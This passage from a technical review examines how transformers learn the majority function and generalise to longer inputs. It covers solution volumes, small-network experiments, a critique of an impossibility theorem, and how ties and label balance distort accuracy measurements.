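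### Whether exact majority has any volume at every length

Zhu and Chiang follow Kövér and colleagues in measuring solutions by volume. Kövér and colleagues studied which settings work at all lengths in transformers with layer normalisation but without log n scaling. They found that the settings that solve parity at every length have zero volume, as do those that solve the first-symbol task. Their first-symbol result is the opposite of Zhu and Chiang's, so the volume depends on the architecture as well as the task. Kövér and colleagues add that failures may not appear in tests at moderate lengths, where their own networks did learn the first-symbol task.

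For majority, they conjecture that the volume is positive. Their proof can't rule this out, because the great majority of strings have zero sensitivity. Their trained networks also learned majority reliably at moderate lengths.

The conjecture looks doubtful. In the cut model, a setting is right at every length only if e is exactly zero, and almost any small change to the weights shifts the cut. A lemma in the same paper also gives reason to doubt the conjecture. It implies that, for any given sufficiently long string, a randomly chosen transformer that is wide enough for its depth will almost certainly give the same answer after any single symbol is flipped. But if the ones in that string outnumber the zeros by one, a correct network must change its answer when a one is flipped to a zero.

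### What the trained networks did

Zhu and Chiang trained 20 networks per task, each from a different random start, on lengths up to N = 51. They checked each network every 500 updates on 1,000 strings of length 51, and stopped training after three perfect checks in a row or after 30,000 updates. For majority, the test strings were 500 random strings and their complements, in which every symbol is flipped, so both labels were equally common.

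Zhu and Chiang trained networks on three tasks, and the results followed the order that the volumes predict, with first symbol ahead of majority and majority ahead of index lookup. This is only modest support, since many other measures of difficulty would give the same order. Index lookup provides better evidence. Among 100 trained networks, those with smaller values of the two error-prone combinations were more accurate at longer lengths, with rank correlations of −0.66 and −0.52. They then changed the attention formula so that the faster-growing error could no longer grow with k². This raised the volume from Θ(1/n³) to Θ(1/n), and accuracy at length 511 rose from 59.6 to 85.1 per cent.

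They made no such test for majority, but they did repeat the majority experiment with other values of N, each time testing at length 10N + 1. The cut model can be compared with these results:

| N | Test length | Worst allowed cut | Average over allowed cuts | Measured mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 111 | 67% | 82% | 83.8% (78.0–89.4) |
| 21 | 211 | 74% | 87% | 91.3% (86.2–95.3) |
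| 31 | 311 | 78% | 89% | 87.1% (82.6–91.5) |
| 41 | 411 | 81% | 90% | 88.5% (84.2–92.2) |
| 51 | 511 | 83% | 91% | 82.6% (77.6–87.5) |

For N up to 41, the measured accuracies are close to what a cut placed at random in the allowed interval would give. At N = 51, the mean is about as low as the worst fixed cut allows, so some of the 20 networks probably did worse than is possible with a fixed cut and a perfect fit. Either a non-zero δ or networks that reached 30,000 updates without fitting length 51 perfectly would explain this. The published results for majority don't distinguish between these explanations.

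The volume analysis led to one clearly wrong prediction, that a position encoding would reduce accuracy on long strings. When Zhu and Chiang added the sinusoidal encoding (sin j, cos j) to the majority network, the volume fell to Θ(1/(n³ log n)), because the network must also cancel the effect of position on its scores. Taken as proportions, the bounds imply that the volume shrinks about 16-fold between lengths 51 and 511 without the encoding and about 1,600-fold with it. Accuracy at length 511 was nevertheless higher with the encoding, at 87.5 per cent against 82.6. Averaged over the five test lengths above N, the sinusoidal networks were ahead for N = 11 and N = 51 and slightly behind for the three values in between, with overlapping confidence intervals each time. The encoding removed nearly all the exact solutions but made little difference to average accuracy. One likely reason is that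 a single mistake on a nearly tied string excludes a network from the volume but barely changes its accuracy on random strings.

Zhu and Chiang acknowledge that the uniform distribution over the cube is an assumption. Real training draws its initial weights from a particular distribution and updates them by gradient descent, and this process may favour a tiny region of the cube or avoid a large one. Their proofs also cover only networks with one layer, one head and a fixed width. Deeper networks may face different constraints, as may networks with residual connections and layer normalisation, which nearly all practical transformers have.

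## What training finds on the majority task

The volume of exact solutions is not enough to predict which solution training will find. Adam Elimadi (2026) examines what training found for one very small network in the blog post *what transformers learn when they solve majority*. The network has so few weights that Elimadi could read the learned rule from them.

### A network with an embedding of one number

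The network has one layer and one attention head. Each symbol is embedded as a single number. After attention, the network averages the results over all positions (mean pooling), and a linear classifier compares the average with a threshold. It has no position encoding, feed-forward network, layer normalisation or residual connection.

Elimadi trained the network on 1,000 random strings of 11 symbols for 20 passes, and repeated this from ten random starts. Each test used 200 new strings. With Adam-type optimisers, all ten networks scored 100 per cent at length 301, about 27 times the training length. With plain gradient descent, the same network did no better than guessing.

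The perfect scores imply that every cut was within about 0.0017 of 1/2. About 4.6 per cent of random strings of length 301 have exactly 151 ones, and as many have exactly 150, so a network with its cut on the wrong side of either count would almost certainly have made a mistake in 200 strings. Fitting all strings of length 11 only requires a cut within 0.045 of 1/2. Symmetry probably explains the extra precision. Swapping ones and zeros in a random string of odd length reverses its label, so apart from chance imbalances in the sample, the data give no reason to move the cut to either side.

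Elimadi also reports a lower figure, an average of 95.5 per cent at length 100, for networks trained on strings of odd length. The two results are compatible because about 8 per cent of random strings of length 100 are ties, which Elimadi labels 0. A network with its cut just above 1/2 classifies every string correctly, while one with its cut just below 1/2 gets the ties wrong and scores about 92 per cent. An even mixture of the two would average about 96 per cent.

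### Optimiser and width

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the error responds to that weight. Adam also divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so every weight moves by roughly the same amount at each step, even if its gradient is small. AdamW is a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly each time.

Elimadi suggests that Adam does better than plain gradient descent on majority because pairs of equal symbols and pairs of unequal symbols push the attention scores in opposite directions. But plain gradient descent may simply have needed larger or more steps. The post gives one learning rate, 0.01, and describes no tuning for either optimiser.

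Plain gradient descent started to learn once the embedding had about 15 dimensions, and its accuracy levelled off at about 95 per cent at length 301. Elimadi counts this as a failure to generalise, which seems harsh, because a network that was wrong only on strings with exactly 151 ones would score 95.4 per cent.

AdamW, by contrast, did worse with larger embeddings. It was perfect in all ten runs at embedding sizes up to 52, but its mean accuracy at length 301 fell to 97.6 per cent at size 112, 88.3 at 512 and 73.5 at 1,024, where six of the ten runs failed. If the other four were perfect, the six averaged about 56 per cent. A network that fits every string of length 11 but has the worst cut those strings allow also scores about 56 per cent at length 301. The wide networks may therefore have learned their training strings but put the cut in a bad place.

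Elimadi attributes the instability in training to excess capacity, but the fixed learning rate could also cause it. Adam changes each weight by a similar amount whatever the width, so a step that changes 1,024 numbers per symbol can change the output far more than a step that changes one. Tuning the learning rate separately for each width would show whether width itself harms training.

### The learned attention is not uniform

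Merrill and colleagues' hand-built solution gives every position the same weight, but none of Elimadi's ten softmax networks came close to equal weights. In all ten, the score was about +0.55 between two equal symbols and about −0.55 between two different ones. The gap is 1.10, and exp(1.10) is about 3, so each position gives about three times as much weight to a symbol of its own value as to one of the other value.

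The ones attend mostly to ones and the zeros mostly to zeros, but these two preferences cancel, so they don't bias the vote. A short calculation that is not in the post shows this. Each score is a product of two embeddings and a constant, so scores of +0.55 and −0.55 mean that the embeddings are equal and opposite. The classifier can shift and rescale its input, so we can count a one as 1 and a zero as 0.

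Take the string 1 0 1 1 0, where p = 0.6. At a position holding a one, the three ones have a weight of 3 each and the two zeros a weight of 1 each, so the ones get 9/11 of the attention. At a position holding a zero, the ones get 3/9. Averaged over the five positions, this is

(3 × 9/11 + 2 × 3/9) / 5 ≈ 0.62.

Uniform attention would have given 0.60. In general, let g be the exponential of the gap. The pooled output m is

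m = p · gp / (gp + 1 − p) + (1 − p) · p / (p + g(1 − p)),

which rearranges to

2m − 1 = (2p − 1) · [g + (g² − 1)p(1 − p)] / [g + (g − 1)²p(1 − p)].

At p = 1/2 the right-hand side is zero, so m = 1/2 at a tie for any gap. When the gap is zero or positive, the fraction is at least 1, and m is above 1/2 exactly when p is. The network therefore computes the same vote in a different way, and because n does not appear in the equation, a threshold of 1/2 is correct at every length. Only a gap below about −1.44 would make this threshold fail, by reversing the order of close votes.

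The cancellation depends on every position acting as a query. In Zhu and Chiang's network, one fixed query collects the whole vote, so a score gap gives one side extra weight that nothing offsets.

### Why the gap settles at 1.10

In the forum version of his post, Elimadi asks why training settles on this value. The formula suggests an answer. Near a tie, the pooled output changes (g² + 4g − 1)/(g + 1)² times as fast as p does:

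| Score gap | Steepness at a tie |
|---|---|
| 0 (uniform attention) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 |
| 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.01 |

The output is steepest at g = 3, a gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which is the value training reached. Close votes are the hardest examples to fit, and 45 per cent of random strings of length 11 have five or six ones. A steeper output separates these two groups more for the same classifier weights, so training should move the gap towards 1.10. The optimal gap barely depends on the string, as it is also 1.10 for six ones in 11 and 1.12 for seven.

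The match could still be a coincidence, since training adjusts the embeddings and the classifier at the same time. If the explanation is right, the gap should stay close to 1.10 at any training length, which is easy to check.

Elimadi also trained the network with saturated attention. Only five of ten runs on odd lengths found a correct solution, but about nine in ten did with 10,000 to 30,000 training strings. One successful run had a gap of 0.09, close to the hand-built solution, and the others had larger gaps.

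The formula for the scores suggests that training fails when both embeddings have the same sign, because ones and zeros then give their highest score to the same symbol. Under saturated attention, every position copies that symbol, and the output is the same for nearly every string. Two random numbers have the same sign half the time, which fits a success rate of about half, though the post does not report the signs.

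The softmax result comes from ten runs of one tiny architecture, reported in a self-published post. The arithmetic behind the mechanism is easy to verify, and Elimadi has published the code. The claims about optimisers and width are weaker, because the learning rate could explain both effects.

### When one position collects the vote

*Solving Mathematical Problems with Transformers* (Fraknói, 2024), a master's thesis at Eötvös Loránd University, studies a noisier version of the task. The input is a string of the digits 0, 1 and 2 followed by an equals sign. The model has to ignore the 2s and output one symbol if there are at least as many 0s as 1s, and another if there are more 1s. It has one attention layer and no position encoding or feed-forward network. It gives its answer at the equals sign, so that position has to combine information from the whole string.

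Training strings had up to 100 digits and test strings had 151 to 200. Fraknói kept the version of each model that did best on strings of 101 to 150 digits, which makes the test a little easier than if the selection had used only strings of up to 100 digits.

A single head with an embedding of one number is enough in principle, and Fraknói gives working weights, but training seldom found a perfect solution. With one head and an embedding of two numbers, 2 runs in 100 were perfect on the test strings. With 16 heads and an embedding of 32 numbers, 34 were perfect and all 100 scored above 98 per cent. Elimadi's much higher success rate came from an easier test. Fraknói's networks had to learn to ignore a third symbol, were tested on well over a thousand strings, and had to get ties right, which means placing the cut above 1/2 but below the next possible fraction. Raising the learning rate helped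 the smallest models until training became unstable.

Fraknói fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each head. In the 16-head models, the classifiers for about half of the heads were more than 95 per cent accurate, and most of the others were close to chance. The good heads gave equal weight to 0s and 1s and very little to 2s. Fraknói also examined two failed heads. One put most of its weight on the 0s, and the other favoured the 2s and largely ignored the 1s.

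The good heads are therefore close to the hand-built solution, attending uniformly to the digits that count. Elimadi's finding that gradient descent never recovers this solution holds for his mean-pooled network, but not for transformers in general. Merrill and colleagues also cite earlier work in which transformers solved synthetic counting tasks with uniform attention.

Steepness near a tie may explain both outcomes. If a head at a single position gives each 0 a weight w times that of each 1, its output near a tie changes 4w/(1 + w)² times as fast as p. This factor is largest, at 1, when w = 1, and drops to 0.75 when w = 3. Equal weights are the steepest choice when one position collects the vote, and a ratio of three to one is the steepest when all positions do. A correct vote does not require the steepest choice in either design. When Fraknói set w by hand to values between 0.5 and 3,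 with the 2s excluded, a refitted classifier remained nearly perfect.

Extra heads seem to help mainly by giving training more chances to produce a good one. Fraknói started some models with 16 heads and removed the worse half each time accuracy on the validation strings reached 95 per cent, until a single head was left. Of these models, 35 in 100 were perfect, compared with 26 in 100 when he switched off 15 of the 16 heads from the start.

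### A theorem that majority cannot be learned

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict all of this in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*. They set out to prove that gradient-based training cannot learn majority, even with exponentially many examples.

Their task is different. Each input has d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the majority of only the bits in a hidden set of k positions, where k is a fixed share of d. The learner sees random labelled strings and has to work out which positions count.

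The theorem covers training for a number of steps polynomial in d, with slightly inexact gradients. It applies to any model whose output varies smoothly with its weights and whose gradients are not too large, so it is not specific to transformers. With a large enough polynomial number of examples, the claimed mean squared error is at least 1 − O(1/d^c) for a positive constant c. With exponentially many, it is at least 1 − e^(−Ω(d)). A model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1, so if these bounds hold, training gains almost nothing over a constant answer.

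Even if the theorem were right, it would not conflict with Elimadi's experiment, where every symbol is counted. With k = d there is only one possible set of relevant positions, and the network doesn't have to find it. His network also has no position encoding, so it has to treat all positions alike, which the learner in the theorem would have to learn. The theorem also covers only a single input length and doesn't apply to longer strings.

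More seriously, the theorem is false as stated. Let k = d/2, and consider a model that ignores the training data and outputs half the majority of all d bits, either +1/2 or −1/2. The sum of the hidden bits and the sum of all the bits have a correlation of about 0.71. Sheppard's formula, a classical result restated in *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014), gives the probability that two such sums have opposite signs as arccos(0.71)/π, or one quarter. The model's squared error is 1/4 when the signs agree and 9/4 when they differ, so its average stays near 0.75 however large d becomes, while the theorem requires it to approach 1.

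The error comes from adapting Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki's proof about parity. For parity, averaging the label of a typical string over all possible hidden sets gives almost exactly zero, so the average gradient contains almost no information about the right set. Chen, Shi and colleagues apply this argument to majority, using an identity that holds only for parity. For example, if a string of 10,000 bits has 5,050 ones, about 84 per cent of the possible hidden halves also have a majority of ones, so the average label is about 0.68. Their proof also treats the majorities over two different sets as if they agreed only half the time, but the majorities over two random halves agree about two thirds of the time.

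Learning a hidden majority is fairly easy. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that random examples are enough to identify the hidden set exactly, by measuring how often each bit agrees with the label. A bit outside the set agrees half the time, while one of 51 hidden bits agrees about 55.6 per cent of the time, a difference that a few thousand examples can reveal. For a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero, the first gradient consists of exactly these correlations. The training procedure in Chen, Shi and colleagues' theorem cannot use them because, unlike ordinary gradient descent, it replaces any gradient that differs much from the average over all hidden sets with that average.

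Parity is hard to learn because no single input bit correlates with the label, which is not true of majority. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that gradient descent with small random disturbances, started from standard random weights, needs a number of steps exponential in the number of relevant bits to make any real progress on parity.

Hidden positions can also make a simpler rule hard to learn. In *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study AND and OR over a hidden set of positions. They prove that a single attention head cannot find the set from inputs and labels alone in any feasible amount of training. It can find the set in one gradient step if the training signal includes intermediate results, such as the products of pairs of relevant bits. With 50 relevant bits, the AND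 of a random string is 1 about once in 10^15 draws. Predicting 0 is therefore almost always right, but the labels give almost no information about which positions matter. A majority label is 1 about half the time and correlates measurably with every relevant bit.

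## How the mix of labels changes with length and misleads experiments

If the bits are fair and the length is odd, the majority label is 1 exactly half the time. At even lengths, ties (usually labelled 0) are common in short strings but rare in long ones, so the share of inputs labelled 1 (the label balance) changes with length even though the rule does not. This changes the score of a model that has learned nothing, so accuracy can rise or fall with length for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

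### Ties and the score of a constant answer

Take a string of n fair random bits, with n even. Of the 2^n equally likely strings, C(n, n/2) are ties, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. The share of ties is therefore t = C(n, n/2)/2^n. Flipping every symbol turns a string with more ones into a string with more zeros, so the remaining strings split evenly between the two, and

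label balance = (1 − t)/2.

At length 2 the four strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only the last has more ones than zeros, so the label balance is 25 per cent. For long strings the share of ties, t, is close to 0.8/√n, so ties become ten times rarer when strings are 100 times as long.

| Length | Ties | Label balance | Score for always answering 0 | Score with a cut just below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
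| 2 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 37.7% | 62.3% | 75.4% |
| 11 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| 101 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 48.7% | 51.3% | 97.5% |

A model that always answers 0 scores 75 per cent at length 2, 62 per cent at length 10 and 54 per cent at length 100. Its answer never depends on the input, but a researcher who saw only those scores might conclude that it had partly learned the rule at short lengths and failed to extend it. The last column has the opposite trend. A model whose cut is slightly below 1/2 gets every tie wrong and every other string right, so its accuracy at even lengths rises with n although its rule never changes. In both cases, accuracy would zigzag with length if the test mixed odd and even lengths.

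Altabaa and colleagues correct for the changing baseline by reporting (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is a model's accuracy and b is the chance-level score for that task and length. This score is 0 for a model at chance and 1 for a perfect one. With b from the fourth column, raw accuracies of 81 per cent at length 10 and 77 per cent at length 100 both give a score of about one half, so the apparent four-point drop disappears.

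Majority is a mild case because its labels stay close to evenly split except in very short strings. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) studies models that infer a rule from labelled examples in their input. Some of the rules were conjunctions, which are true only if several chosen bits all have the right value. On uniformly random inputs, a classifier that always gives the same answer can exceed 99 per cent accuracy on such rules. The researchers therefore changed the input distribution so that each label made up at least 30 per cent of the examples.

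### Bits that favour one symbol

Biased bits, like ties, can make the label balance shift with length. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the number of ones has a mean of 0.6n and a standard deviation that grows only as √n, so a majority of ones becomes more likely as the string gets longer. The label is 1 for 75 per cent of strings at length 11, 93 per cent at length 51 and 98 per cent at length 101. A model that always answers 1 would therefore seem to generalise well, with its best scores at the lengths furthest from its training data.

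Biased bits can also hide a real error. Consider the rule from earlier sections that answers 1 when the fraction of ones exceeds a cut of 0.545. It is right on every string of length 11. At longer lengths its score depends heavily on how the experimenter draws the strings:

| Test strings | Length 11 | Length 101 | Length 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair bits | 100% | 66% | 50% |
| Bits that are 1 with probability 0.6 | 100% | 87% | over 99.9% |
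| Number of ones drawn uniformly from 0 to n | 100% | 95% | 95.5% |

The misplaced threshold causes a higher error rate as n grows when the bits are fair, because the fraction of ones concentrates around 1/2. With the biased bits, the fraction concentrates around 0.6, where the threshold still gives the correct label, so the error rate falls as n grows.

The third row describes a common sampling method, in which the experimenter picks the number of ones uniformly from 0 to n and then shuffles the string. This spreads the fraction of ones evenly between 0 and 1 at every length, so a cut at 0.545 misclassifies about 4.5 per cent of long strings, regardless of their length. For fair bits at length 301, the formula for a misplaced cut gives the same rule an error rate of about 44 per cent.

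Both ways of drawing strings are legitimate, but the same score means different things under each. When n is large, fair bits test close votes almost exclusively, while uniform counts test the whole range of fractions and include very few close votes. At length 1,001, a network can score 95 per cent on uniform counts with a cut that is off by 0.05, but on fair bits the cut must be within about 0.002 of the right place.

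### Five training sets and one test length

Ties also affect training. Adam Elimadi examined this in *what transformers learn when they solve majority*, using the one-layer network from the previous section. Networks trained on strings of length 11 stayed accurate on longer strings, but those trained on strings of length 10 became steadily less accurate as the test strings got longer. Elimadi first suspected that the network was sensitive to whether the length was odd or even. To test this, he trained networks on five kinds of data, with ten random starts each, and tested every network on 200 strings of length 100.

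| Training strings | Ties | Labels 0/1 | Mean accuracy at length 100 | Lowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: odd length, random | none | 50/50 | 95.5% (± 4.7) | 88.0% |
| B: even length, random | about 22% | about 61/39 | 70.9% (± 2.7) | 65.0% |
| C: even length, no ties, balanced | none | 50/50 | 95.8% (± 4.5) | 88.0% |
| D: even length, many ties, balanced | 30% | 50/50 | 54.5% (± 3.0) | 48.5% |
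| E: even length, no ties, imbalanced | none | 35/65 | 95.8% (± 4.7) | 87.5% |

Training on even lengths does no harm without ties (C), and neither does label imbalance without ties (E). Ties do harm even when the two labels are equally common (D). Elimadi concludes that ties are the only cause of the failure. He also trained the same network on OR, whose label is 1 if the string contains at least one 1. OR has no ties at any length, and training on even lengths did no harm.

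Elimadi's explanation is that majority has no answer on a tie. His networks learn an attention pattern in which each symbol gives more weight to symbols of its own value. A tied string contains as many pairs of unlike symbols as of like ones, so he argues that it does not push the networks towards this pattern, and that labelling it 0 adds a signal that conflicts with the pattern. He points out that Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem in a related task, finding the most frequent symbol in a sequence, by altering tied inputs so that each had a unique answer.

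### What ties do to the cut

The cut offers a simpler explanation for condition B. With ties labelled 0, every string has a defined label, which is 1 if there are more ones than zeros and 0 otherwise. A network with a cut at 0.505 would follow this rule perfectly at length 100. But any cut between 0.5 and 0.6 fits the strings of length 10, and the middle of that range, 0.55, is too high for length 100.

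Among strings of length 10, the largest fraction of ones with the label 0 is 0.5, from the ties, and the smallest with the label 1 is 0.6. Training is likely to put the cut near their midpoint, 0.55. The two fractions are 5/11 and 6/11 at length 11, and 0.4 and 0.6 at length 10 without ties. In both cases the midpoint is exactly 1/2. So this account predicts that A, C and E should succeed and that B should fail.

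It also predicts how badly B should fail. At length 100, a cut at 0.55 misclassifies every string with 51 to 54 ones, and a slightly higher cut also misclassifies those with 55. The misclassified strings make up 27.6 per cent of random strings in the first case and 32.5 per cent in the second, so accuracy should be between 67 and 72 per cent. Elimadi measured 70.9 per cent. The training length in condition B may have been 12 rather than 10, because the shares in the table (22 per cent ties and a 61/39 split) fit 12 slightly better. The midpoint would then be 0.542 and the predicted accuracy 72 per cent.

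Other findings in the post fit this account better than Elimadi's own. His plot of the learned attention scores includes softmax networks trained on even lengths, including ties, and they cluster around the same gap of about 1.10 as the networks trained on odd lengths. The attention pattern therefore did form, which leaves the classifier's threshold as the likely difference. The steady decline in accuracy with length also suggests a fixed threshold in the wrong place, since a network that had learned nothing would do badly at every length. The ten runs in condition B vary by 2.7 points, about as much as chance alone would produce with 200 test strings, so they probably all had nearly the same threshold.

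Condition D is harder to explain this way. Raising the share of ties from 22 to 30 per cent should move the cut only slightly, and a cut near 0.55 would again give about 70 per cent accuracy, but the networks averaged 54.5. Always answering 0 would score 54.0 per cent at length 100 if the test set includes ties, and the variation between runs is again what chance would produce. Either the cut moved to 0.6 or higher, or, as Elimadi believes, these networks never learned majority vote. Their accuracy at the training length would show which, but he doesn't report it.

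Relabelling the ties would separate the two explanations. If every tie were labelled 1, the cut should move to about 0.45 and the networks should instead answer 1 too often. If ties were randomly labelled, half 0 and half 1, the cut should return to 1/2 and accuracy should recover. On Elimadi's account, however, randomly labelled ties should do as much harm as before, because they still don't push the network towards the right attention pattern and their labels are even less consistent.

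### Ties in the test set

The previous section attributed the mean of 95.5 per cent in condition A to a mixture of networks, some with a cut just above 1/2 and some with a cut just below it that get every tie wrong. The same mixture would explain why C and E also stop near 96 per cent, if the test strings included ties. Elimadi doesn't say whether he kept ties, but his other results make it nearly certain that he did, because a network accurate enough to score 100 per cent at length 301 can't get any string of length 100 wrong except a tie.

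The spread of the results also fits. An even mixture would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and a lowest run of 88 would not be unusual in samples of 200. Elimadi reports similar figures for A, C and E. So the ceiling reflects how he labelled ties, and the networks might well have scored 100 per cent if he had tested them at length 101.

### Imbalance that varies with length

In all five conditions Elimadi trained at a single length and tested at length 100, so he never varied the label balance from one length to another. The effect of doing so matters more for length generalisation. Condition E shows that a steady surplus of one label at one length does little harm to this network. The surplus in E may also be the opposite of the one in B. If the table gives the share of 0s first throughout, as it must in B, then E has too many 1s, whereas ties produce too many 0s.

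Elimadi's network also could not have used length as a clue to the label, even if the two had been related, because its output depends only on the fraction of ones. Many other networks can detect length. The average of a set of position vectors changes with n, and so does the attention weight on a start symbol, which is 1/(n + 1) if attention is uniform. A recurrent network can count its steps.

Such a network can fit its training data partly by learning which lengths go with which labels. If the bits are fair and tied strings are labelled 0, length is a weak clue, useful mainly for guessing 0 on short strings of even length. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, length is a much stronger clue, because long strings almost always have the label 1. A model that relied on it would do well on longer strings from the same source but badly on strings of fair bits.

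*Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (2022) reports that when documents in one class tend to be longer than those in another, transformer classifiers learn to use the difference in length instead of the content. The researchers could also make a classifier depend on length by introducing such a difference into a dataset. They reduced the effect by removing documents whose lengths occurred in only one class, or by generating extra training examples with a language model.

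### Sampling by length

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by choosing the length and the label before the string. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, trained networks to accept or reject strings according to 18 rules, one of them majority. In their general procedure for producing the data, they first pick each example's label at random, so about half the strings are positive (they satisfy the rule). For a positive string, they then pick a length, with all possible lengths equally likely, and draw a string of exactly that length.

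For rules that a finite automaton can check, Butoi and colleagues generate strings by letting the automaton take random transitions. On its own, the automaton would stop at an unpredictable length, so they first compute, for every state and every number i, the chance that it finishes successfully after exactly i more symbols. When they draw a string, they weight each possible next symbol by its chance of leading to a successful finish at the chosen length, so every string has that length.

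No finite automaton can check majority, because the running tally can grow without limit, so Butoi and colleagues sample positive strings directly. They pick a length uniformly, pick the number of ones uniformly among the values that give a majority, and shuffle the bits. To get a negative string, they generate either fair random bits or a positive string with a few random edits, with equal probability, and try again if the result is positive. Ties count as negative.

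The edits are meant to produce hard negatives, which look like positives but have the other label. For majority, they will rarely succeed. When the number of ones is uniformly distributed, few positive strings of length 250 are close enough to a tie, so fewer than one in a hundred edited strings will lose their majority of ones. If Butoi and colleagues choose between the two methods afresh at each attempt, nearly all the long negatives are therefore plain random strings. The labels stay close to balanced at almost every length, but the fraction of ones is spread evenly from 1/2 to 1 in the positives and bunched just below 1/2 in the long negatives.

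Butoi and colleagues trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on 5,010 strings of up to 500. They compared a transformer with sinusoidal position encodings, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with an additional memory cell that it can use as a counter. All had five layers and about 64,000 weights. On majority the results were:

| Network | Mean accuracy over 10 runs | Best run |
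|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 97% (± 4) | 99.6% |
| LSTM | 95% (± 4) | 100% |
| Simple recurrent network | 90% (± 3) | 95% |

Majority was one of only three rules on which the transformer had the highest mean of the three networks. Of the 11 rules that finite automata cannot recognise, it was the only one that any network solved perfectly. Butoi and colleagues also plotted the results of each network's best run at each input length. On majority, the transformer's errors did not grow much with length, while the simple recurrent network's did.

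These scores are hard to compare with scores on fair bits, because the positive strings are mostly lopsided. A cut at 0.53 would score about 97 per cent on this test at any length, as the transformer did on average, but only 65 per cent on fair random strings of length 301. Zhu and Chiang measured a much lower score, 82.6 per cent, on fair bits at length 511, but a fixed cut at 0.51 would produce that score and would reach 99 per cent on the data of Butoi and colleagues.

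Test accuracy also falls much more when the cut is too low than when it is too high. A cut that is 0.01 too high lowers accuracy by about one point, since few positives have a fraction of ones just above 1/2. A cut that is 0.01 too low lowers it by more than ten points at length 250, because many negatives are just below 1/2. The training data have the same shape, so training favours a cut that is too high if the network can't separate the two labels sharply. About 8 per cent of the test strings are no longer than the training strings, which raises the average slightly.

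### Choosing which network to report

Every training run produces many versions of a network, and the experimenter has to pick one. Butoi and colleagues used a validation set, a separate collection of strings, to adjust the learning rate, decide when to stop training and choose which version to keep. They ran each experiment twice, once with validation strings of up to 40 symbols and once with strings of up to 80.

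Validation on short strings gives no information about how the rule continues beyond length 40, so the result reflects what the network does at longer lengths without guidance. Validation on longer strings favours versions of the network that happen to extend well. This fairly tests whether the architecture can represent the rule at all, but not whether ordinary training would lead to it.

The longer validation strings made little difference to the transformer on majority. Butoi and colleagues trained it with four combinations of objectives, adding tasks such as predicting the next symbol to the basic task of accepting or rejecting a string. For each combination, mean accuracy on the long test differed by one percentage point or less between the two validation sets. The models with the lowest validation loss scored 99.8 per cent or better on either set, and 100 per cent on new strings of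 up to 40 symbols. Strings of up to 80 symbols are apparently too short to reveal the errors in the cut-off between accepting and rejecting that matter at 500 symbols.

The choice of headline figure made about as much difference. Butoi and colleagues reported the mean for whichever of the four combinations did best on the long test strings. The transformer's means on majority ranged from 94.6 to 96.9 per cent with short validation strings, so reporting the best one gained up to 2.3 points. The "best run" column is the maximum over 40 networks, also picked on the test strings. They say that nobody could choose a model this way in practice, and they use the maximum only to find out what each architecture can do.

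### A protocol for majority experiments

Ties are the easiest problem to remove. Using only odd lengths, as Zhu and Chiang did, eliminates them and centres on 1/2 the range of cutoffs that separate the two labels. Experimenters who need even lengths can discard ties from both the training and test sets, as Elimadi did for the training data in conditions C and E, or state how ties are labelled and report accuracy on them separately.

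Labels should be balanced at each length, because a dataset that is balanced overall can still label most short strings 0 and most long strings 1. For majority at odd lengths, adding the complement of every string (each symbol flipped) balances the labels. *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark of rules that finite automata can check, has the same number of strings at every length from 20 to 29 in its training sets, and at every length from 31 to 50 in its long test sets. Half the strings in each test set are positive. Experimenters should report the score of the best constant answer at each length alongside the accuracy, so that readers can see whether a change in accuracy is more than a change in the baseline.

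Accuracy on random strings should be broken down by closeness to a tie. In half of its test sets, *MLRegTest* pairs each positive string with a negative one that is a single edit away. The equivalent pair for majority is a string with (n + 1)/2 ones and the same string with one of its 1s flipped. On a test made only of such pairs, a network with the correct threshold scores 100 per cent and one with any other threshold scores exactly 50, at any length, so the test reveals even small errors that random strings would hide.

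A network without position encodings ignores the order of its input, so testing one string for each possible number of ones covers every input of a given length. At length 511, this takes 512 strings instead of 2^511. The cut is the count at which the answer changes from 0 to 1, and repeating the test at several lengths shows whether it shifts. Testing a network with position encodings takes several shuffled strings per count, because its answer may depend on where the ones are.

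Several random starts are essential, because runs that are indistinguishable at the training lengths can behave very differently beyond them. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found this for the addition of two numbers in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. With the right data format and position encoding, their transformers could generalise to 2.5 times the training length, but the results varied widely with the initial weights and the order of the training examples. On majority, the LSTMs of Butoi and colleagues averaged 86 per cent in one setting with a standard deviation of 18 points, so at least one run was near chance while others were close to perfect. Here the individual scores, or at least the lowest one, are more informative than the mean. Each run also needs enough test strings, because chance alone moves an accuracy of 70 per cent by about 3 points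 with 200 strings and by about 1 point with 2,000.

The last precaution is to choose the learning rate, the stopping point and the version of the network without using any string longer than N. Zhu and Chiang did this by validating only at length N. If the validation set includes longer strings, the experimenter should measure length generalisation from the longest of them. In the second design of Butoi and colleagues, this means measuring from 80 symbols instead of 40, so a test at length 500 is about 6 times, rather than 12 times, the longest length that influenced the result.

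## What length-independent bounds for transformers show

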